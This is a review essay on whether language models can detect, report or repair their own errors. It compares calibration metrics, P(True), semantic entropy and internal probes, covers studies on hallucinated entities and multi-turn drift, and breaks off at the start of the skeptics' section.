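# Whether language models know when they are lost in open-ended generation, and the case for caution

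## What it means for a model to know that it is lost

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. This procedure does not ensure that fluent text is true. Researchers have therefore asked for several years whether a model carries information about its own mistakes, meaning that its internal activity, its probabilities or its replies differ between right and wrong answers. This field is called confidence estimation or uncertainty quantification, and much of its evidence comes from trivia questions, multiple choice and short arithmetic problems. But people also ask models for reports and code, hold long conversations with them, and hand whole jobs to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as search or a code editor.

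A model can repeat the same false claim across long texts but give inconsistent answers when asked about it directly. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that wrote a biography of a historical figure, got the person's profession wrong and invented the rest to match. Its further biographies of the person told much the same false story. When the researchers asked only about the profession, in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

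In a parallel case, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect with a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates, a landmark tower and two awards. All eleven claims in the text were false. Three of the five biographies that the researchers sampled supported the claim that Byrne is an Irish architect, so a reader who compared them would have found some reassurance. When asked three times for only his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

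"Civil engineer" is also wrong, so the short question revealed instability rather than a correct answer that the biography had concealed. That instability is a sign that the model had little basis for "architect" in the first place. It doesn't show in the biography because every token after "architect" depends on that word, so the model adds a firm and buildings to match.

### Constrained tasks, open-ended tasks and getting lost

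Naming Byrne's profession is a constrained task, meaning one with a fixed set of options or one short answer that someone can check. Writing his biography is open-ended generation, in which the model chooses the content, length and structure of its output. The difference affects measurement as much as difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that any score of a model's self-knowledge needs a confidence and a verdict on correctness for each output. Researchers can check a trivia answer against a key, but a biography with nine true statements and two false ones can't be marked simply right or wrong. Many different biographies would also be acceptable, so there is no single target text whose probability they could look up. Researchers therefore usually work at claim level, splitting the text into separate statements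 and scoring each one, as Fan and colleagues did with Byrne.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. A programmer who asks for a Python function leaves the form open but can run tests on the result. A clerk can look up the citations in a legal memo, but nobody can mark its argument right or wrong in the same way.

The word "lost" comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took instructions that models handle well in a single message and revealed them piece by piece over a conversation. One of their examples asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that has already answered will have said three hours, but the right answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour. The models tested tended to commit to such early answers and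 keep relying on them after receiving the missing facts. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues dispute the diagnosis, blaming a gap between what users intend and how models interpret it rather than a lack of capability.

On either account, a model is lost when its output has gone wrong in a way that makes what follows unreliable, whether or not the model shows any sign of detecting this. If a biography wrongly calls its subject an "Irish architect" in the first line, the model is lost, because the later claims about the firm, the tower and the awards all depend on that description. A false date in the last line is only an error, since no later claims depend on it.

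### Detecting, reporting and repairing

The claim that a model "knows" it has gone wrong can mean that it detects the error, reports it or repairs it, and each can occur without the others. To detect an error, the model needs some signal that differs between its right and wrong outputs. To report the error, it must convey that signal in the text the user sees. To repair the error, it must replace the wrong output with a correct one.

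Detection without reporting is the best-known case. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images as well as text, on pictures degraded by low light, compression and other damage. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in a low-light condition where it got only 22% right. But when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, its internal confidence was higher for the right one 82% to 99% of the time, depending on the condition. These numbers are rough because each condition had only about 100 images, but the contrast is far too large to be noise.

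Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, could spot and fix its own errors. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. On a second attempt, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but the new answers were right about a third of the time in both groups. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

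It also matters whether a signal detects a mistaken step or predicts a wrong final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and ran them through small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly. The same probe did little better than chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. A monitor built on it would flag nearly every planted error, including those the model recovered from.

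A model can repair a wrong solution without detecting the error, because it can simply solve the problem again. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to grade-school word problems from three older models. Li asked each model whether its solution was correct, then separately told it to check its work and correct any errors. In a further test, the model located its own mistake and received that location as a hint.

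| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but corrected no larger a share than Claude 3 Haiku, which recognised hardly any and corrected almost three in ten. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to detect errors, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. Li also concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with hints. These numbers are too small to show whether hints help or hurt.

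Finding where an output went wrong is arguably a separate ability. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of failed conversations, cites earlier work which found that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error once they are told where it is. Li's hints came from the models themselves and may have pointed to the wrong step. Even a reasonably accurate hint doesn't guarantee a fix. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes flagged faulty steps in word problems and the researchers prompted the model to revise them. With the best prompt wording, it fixed 11.8% of the flagged errors.

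### Calibration and discrimination

In this literature, confidence is any number or phrase, extracted from a model or stated by it, that represents how likely its output is to be right. It can be good or bad in two separate ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency of success. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Write $p_i$ for the confidence in output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sort the $N$ outputs into $M$ bands by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

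$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of outputs in band $m$. If a model gives 80% confidence to half of its answers and gets 60% of those right, that band adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

The Brier score does without bands. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

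$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and the same answer given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by giving the true probabilities.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than wrong ones; some papers call it ranking. Its measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a much simpler reading than its name. Draw one correct output and one wrong output at random, with confidences $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

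$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The pairwise percentages for Qwen2-VL's internal confidence are AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. All the answers fall into a single band, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is exactly 0. But the 30 errors have the same confidence as the 70 correct answers, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. A user who sets a confidence threshold of 60% accepts all the errors, and raising the threshold to 80% rejects every answer. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, a middling figure that comes entirely from the mix of right and wrong answers.

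A second model also gets 70 out of 100 but is badly overconfident, assigning 96% confidence to each right answer and 92% to each wrong one. With ten equal bands, all its answers fall in the top band, where average confidence is about 0.95 and accuracy is 0.7, so its ECE is about 0.25. With twenty bands the ECE is about 0.30, because the value depends on how the bands are drawn. Its Brier score, about 0.26, is also worse than the first model's. Yet its AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 94% rejects every wrong answer while keeping every right one.

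Real systems show milder versions of both patterns. The models tested in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) separated right from wrong answers well but still had high ECE. The reverse pattern is easy to produce, because pulling every confidence towards the model's average accuracy is enough to lower ECE. Standard rescaling methods did this in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), and their AUROC remained poor. Gemma's trivia answers are an intermediate case. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13, while the probabilities of its answer tokens had nearly the same AUROC, 0.76, but a higher ECE of 0.20.

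Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, since it doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. That is fair for a user who needs to weigh a 5% risk against a 20% one, but AUROC matters more for finding errors. With a set of marked examples, an engineer can relabel the second model's 96% and 92% as "right" and "wrong", but can't use confidence to pick out errors from a model that gives 70% every time. Their own motivating example, a model whose few errors are flagged, requires good discrimination, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

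### Five ways to read a model's confidence

The formulas need a confidence value as input. Researchers have five main ways to obtain it, which *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) and similar comparisons sort partly by how much access to the model each requires.

- Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. Their product, adjusted for length, gives a figure for the whole answer, but only to someone who can see the probabilities.
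- In self-judgement, a new prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The confidence, which papers write as P(True), is the probability that the model puts on replying "true".
- Verbalised confidence is confidence that the model states in words or numbers when asked, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. Users also read confidence into unprompted hedges and into abstention, when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know.
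- Agreement among repeated samples comes from asking the same thing several times and comparing the replies. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, measures how much the replies differ in meaning, so that a change of wording does not count.
- Probes read the model's internal activations. They need access to the model's inner workings, and someone has to train them on examples already marked right or wrong.

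These readings can disagree about the same answer. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), researchers asked models to rate beforehand how likely they were to come up with an answer, then compared that rating with sampling, self-judgement and a probe on the same items. The stated rating did no better than chance, while signals computed from the model did better. Those signals may not show hidden self-knowledge, because the failure rate of five other models on an item predicted a model's failures better than any probe did. A probe may therefore be detecting that a question is hard for language models in general, which is useful to know but has little to do with introspection. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Most of what its probes found was already present in the model's output probabilities but was obscured by a badly placed threshold.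 The part that no adjustment of those probabilities could recover added only 0.008 to 0.076 AUROC.

"Know" is therefore best understood in a modest sense. A model knows that it is lost to the extent that it produces a signal that someone can use, in time to act, to tell the outputs that have gone wrong from those that have not. The available signals depend on who is checking. A laboratory can train probes on its own models, whereas a person using a chat window can only read the text and perhaps ask again.

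### Two positions and a practical question

On one view, models have usable knowledge of their own errors, and the remaining problem is mostly getting them to express it, which better training and prompts should help with. This view draws heavily on a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues, recounted in *Certainty robustness* (2026), that sufficiently large models can predict, to some extent, when their answers are right. Later work with probes also supports it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes outperformed the models' stated confidence in all three domains tested. For recall and logical reasoning, they nearly halved the calibration error and raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15.

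Skeptics argue that this knowledge weakens outside constrained tasks. A model can check a trivia answer against what it has learned, one fact at a time, but a long text supplies its own context, and a false premise near the top makes later falsehoods more probable, as it did for the architect Rory Byrne. Researchers have yet to agree on how to define confidence and correctness for free-form text, which makes the weakness hard to test for. Skeptics can accept every result on trivia questions and still doubt that the results carry over to a forty-page report.

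People who build products have to act before the dispute is settled, and the model developers' documents are little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. A company that uses a model on contracts or patient records must still decide which outputs a person will check, and whether to use the model's confidence in choosing them.

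## The case that models can tell when they are wrong

People who think that models can tell when they are wrong argue that a model's probabilities, repeated answers and activations differ depending on whether it is right, and that a well-chosen question or a small classifier can detect the difference. They seldom rely on what a model says about itself unprompted. Most of the evidence comes from questions with one right answer, though some of the strongest recent work covers long texts.

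### Asking a model about its own answers

The modern version of the argument comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated.

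Accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. A model can rank a few options without judging whether any of them is true, so the researchers also showed the models a single proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

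The true/false format also works for free answers. A model can name the first US president as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president", and its probability is spread over all such wordings, so the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of confidence. A true/false question gathers the judgement into one token. The procedure for obtaining P(True) has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. The researchers sample at temperature 1, which means that they draw each token with the probability the model gives it.
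2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposal and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability that the model puts on "(A)" is P(True).

In a stronger version, the second prompt also lists five answers sampled from the model. In one example, the question is who the third US president was, the "brainstormed ideas" are Monroe, Jefferson (twice), Adams and Washington, and the model has to say whether Monroe is right. Showing the model these alternatives helped a good deal with short answers but less with code and written-out mathematics.

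Across trivia, arithmetic, word problems, passage completion and Python functions, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. The gap grew with model size, which suggested to the researchers that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging a smaller model's answers than a larger one's.

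Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a value head, a small output layer that produces one number, and trained the whole model to predict these labels. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's P(IK) after training on trivia only and after training on the first four tasks.

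| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to other tasks, but on three of the four it was weak at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and its calibration was often poor. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also responded sensibly to new information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training for P(IK) had included no such articles.

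*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same reformulation to PaLM-2 and GPT-3, two older models from Google and OpenAI. The models compared several of their own answers or judged them one at a time, sometimes with a "none of the above" option. One of the two test sets contained summaries, which have no single correct wording. The models' scores for their own answers tracked the quality of the text better than its probability did.

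### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy can flag some wrong answers without requiring a model to judge itself. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a detector of "confabulations", which are wrong answers that could easily have been different on another random draw. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

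The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over them.

Write $P(c\mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in group $c$. Semantic entropy is

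$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

The standard version estimates $P(c\mid x)$ from the probabilities of the sampled texts. A simpler version, which works without access to those probabilities, uses the share of samples in each group and performs about as well.

Suppose that, of ten answers about sotorasib, six mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It can range from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. A measure that compared wording instead of meaning would give 2.30 whenever no two answers had identical wording, even if they all named the same protein.

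Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wording. A classifier trained on activations reached 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows what users will ask.

Longer texts require an extra step, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This entropy separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether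 a claim was likely to be true.

The same calculation flags Rory Byrne's false profession. "Architect" appears in the biography and one of the three short answers, and "civil engineer" appears in the other two. These two groups of two have an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two groups.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than the 2022 work suggested, and "just don't know they know what they don't know". But the method can't detect a mistake a model makes every time. If all ten samples name the same wrong protein, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers.

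### Why learning to predict tokens could calibrate meanings

Semantic entropy ranks answers by risk, but it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple looked for such a probability in the same kind of samples in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its answers are right.

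The team ran more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Small models get more answers wrong, but their sampled answers also vary more.

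This is surprising, because training on next tokens contains no explicit reward for calibration over meanings. The explanation lies in the training loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. Consider the questions on which a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of its favoured answer. Let $c$ be its confidence and $a$ its accuracy on these questions, multiply the probability of each such wording by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the total is 1. The average loss changes by

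$$\Delta L(\tau)=\ln\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\,\tau$$

With $c=0.7$ and $a=0.6$, the best choice is $e^{\tau}\approx 0.64$, which reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question and brings confidence down to exactly 60%. If $c$ equals $a$, no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then argue that training is unlikely to leave loss that such an easy adjustment could remove.

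A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings it must adjust its probabilities from the first token. To do that, it must estimate how likely its answer is to mean "Paris" before writing anything. The theory predicts calibration only where a model can easily learn to make that estimate. To test this, the team trained small adapters, sets of added weights, to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone. Where the adapters succeeded, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the explanation still assumes that training finds all the easy gains, and there are only partial proofs of that.

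The theory also indicates where calibration may fail:

- Training that rewards preferred replies does not use the loss on which the argument depends. In one family of Mistral models, a version trained with direct preference optimisation, a method of this kind, was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated.
- When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it usually can't foresee where the reasoning will end. Base models that did this on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems the most common answer was almost always right, but it had much less than the whole of the vote.
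- Questions unlike the training data fall outside the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

The assistants in use today have usually had preference training and often reason at length, so good calibration in base models doesn't guarantee good calibration in a product. Defenders can reply that later training distorts the scale of a model's confidence without erasing the signal. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant model looked badly miscalibrated, but that adjusting its probabilities with a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They also warned that heavier training might do damage that this simple correction can't undo. Other researchers train models to state calibrated confidence directly.

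### Right answers that a model encodes but doesn't give

Probes look for the signal more directly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested Mistral and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on ten datasets and found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". Earlier work had usually read the last token of the reply. For one Mistral model, moving the probe to the answer itself raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. P(True) scored 0.66 and 0.48 on the same data.

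They then had the model answer each question 30 times and chose the answer that the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks tested. It barely helped where the model was already mostly right, but accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, or was split between the two. Part of this gain comes from how the researchers sorted the questions, because a majority vote always fails on questions grouped by having a wrong majority answer. But the probe often found the right answer among more frequent wrong ones, which repeated sampling alone can't do. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a tendency to produce likely text may override information about which answer is true.

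When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the probes rarely beat a score computed from the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that required similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several "skill-specific" signals of truth rather than one general signal. An engineer who trains a probe on trivia questions therefore has little reason to trust it when the model is working with contracts.

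Consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses, were also harder to detect from the activations than inconsistent ones. A second set of probes, used to predict a model's behaviour over the 30 attempts, identified questions that would produce more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions that would produce the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

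### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

A probe can find information that the model never uses. An internal mechanism that changes the model's behaviour would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge, and Anthropic researchers reported one in 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, either answers a factual question or responds that it does not know.

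*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that the model it studied declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates what the paper calls "known entity" features, patterns of internal activity that inhibit this default, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place. If the features activate by mistake, the model answers without the facts it needs and makes something up. The Anthropic team checked its findings by suppressing or injecting features and observing how the output changed.

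*Do I Know This Entity?*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, also supports the idea. It found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and describes them as a form of self-knowledge. These directions affect whether the model answers or abstains. A small experiment posted on a forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, shows how the mechanism can misfire. The experimenter added features specific to Michael Jordan, at double strength, to the invented name "Michael Batkin". The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the model's top prediction.

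This evidence comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "knowing that one doesn't know", because the signal helps determine what the model does. But the signal tracks familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. A model may recognise the name of a racing-car designer without having learned what he did for a living. The tracing method also gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts that the Anthropic team tried, so it is unclear how often this mechanism determines the outcome.

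### Flagging invented names as the model writes

The strongest evidence for open-ended generation comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They built probes that score every token as a model writes, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Entities suit this purpose because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim can't be checked until it is complete.

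For training data, the team prompted models for long, detailed replies on many subjects, including biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then marked each entity as supported or unsupported. In its simplest form the probe computes, for each token $i$,

$$p_i=\sigma\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the model's activation at that token, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, since in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also adds a small adapter to the model. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote Byrne's biography.

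| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy lost much of its predictive power on long replies, while the probes lost less. The medical questions came from a dataset the team had kept out of training, and the mathematics test was a different kind of task. Mathematical solutions contain no names to invent, so the probes probably detect something broader than fabricated entities. The comparison with semantic entropy isn't quite even, because the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled samples and semantic entropy needs none. But it shows that useful information about errors is still available in long-form writing, at least to someone with access to the model's activations.

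Long training examples were essential. Probes trained only on trivia remained about 0.10 AUROC behind on long replies, regardless of the number of trivia questions in training, but probes trained on long replies lost less than 0.05 on trivia.

An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold where the best probe wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, it caught 72% of invented ones. In a report with 80 genuine entities and 20 invented ones, that would mean about 14 correct flags, 8 false alarms and 6 missed inventions. The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. When the team planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities.

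Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They judge that the probes aren't good enough for production use. The probes also don't reliably detect false relationships between real things, such as a real judge credited with a real ruling that someone else wrote.

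### Correctness, difficulty or opinion

A high AUROC doesn't show what a signal represents, whether the signal comes from a probe or from research agents' final confidence, which has reached an AUROC of 0.85. A probe might detect that a question is hard, or that the model endorses its own answer. Both usually correlate with correctness, so a probe that detects either one can score well without any direct information about whether the answer is right.

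Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only the general difficulty of a question. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, the two models would give similar scores to the same questions. Instead, each gave higher scores on average to the questions that it alone had got right. A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. This shows some self-knowledge, but the gap is small. In a second test, each model was trained to predict both models' successes. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but it predicted A's successes just as well as A did.

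Later results point the same way. In *Knowing Without Naming*, other models' failures predicted a model's failures better than any probe did. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when checking another model's text, which means that much of what it detects can't be knowledge private to the model that wrote the text.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however. It is the same for all 30 answers to one question, yet Orgad and colleagues' probes could choose the better ones. The probes may be detecting the model's own judgement of each answer. Lu (2026) designed a test for this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*.

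Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Lu chose one of each and separately asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The analysis included only firm judgements, where the probability of "yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%. This gave four groups of answers: right and endorsed (A), right but rejected (B), wrong but endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). Most studies can't separate correctness from the model's opinion because A and D dominate their data. Comparing B with C can separate them, because a signal of correctness should rank B above C, while a signal of opinion should rank C above B.

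From the average activations $\mu$ of the four groups, recorded before the model received the question about belief, Lu computed one direction for opinion and one for correctness:

$$W_{\text{opinion}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\right],\qquad W_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\right]$$

The two directions sum to $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the difference between the means for right answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. A probe trained on these clear cases therefore mixes the two directions. Lu fitted the directions on mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. Both tests used only the conflicting groups, B and C. The table gives the AUROC of each direction for the property it is meant to detect.

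| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Opinion | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
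| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The opinion direction beat chance every time, while the correctness direction always fell below 0.5. The correctness direction therefore followed opinion too, usually ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected. A simple contrast between all right and all wrong answers also followed opinion, although it used no information about the model's judgements. The gap between the two directions remained when Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers. It also remained when Lu fitted the directions only on differences between two answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. Staying within one subject helped little, as the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight conditions on new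 questions of the same kind as those used for fitting.

This seriously weakens the claim that a probe detects truth. It weakens the claim that a probe is useful less, because Lu deliberately selected cases where opinion and correctness conflict, which are a minority in ordinary use. The study tested simple directions computed from averages in four models of at most 14 billion parameters. It didn't test more complex, nonlinear probes, so the adapter-based probes of Obeso and colleagues may hold up better on long text.

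But the conflicting cases include the errors that most need catching. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B about its wrong trivia answers, for example, it judged about two-thirds of them correct. A detector that only reproduced these judgments would miss all of those errors.

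## The case that this ability weakens outside constrained tasks

Skeptics argue that a model's knowledge of its own errors depends on the conditions of trivia questions and multiple-choice tests, which give it very little to judge. When a question comes with options, the model can recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or find it by ruling out the others. A short answer makes only one claim, so one number can describe the model's confidence in it.

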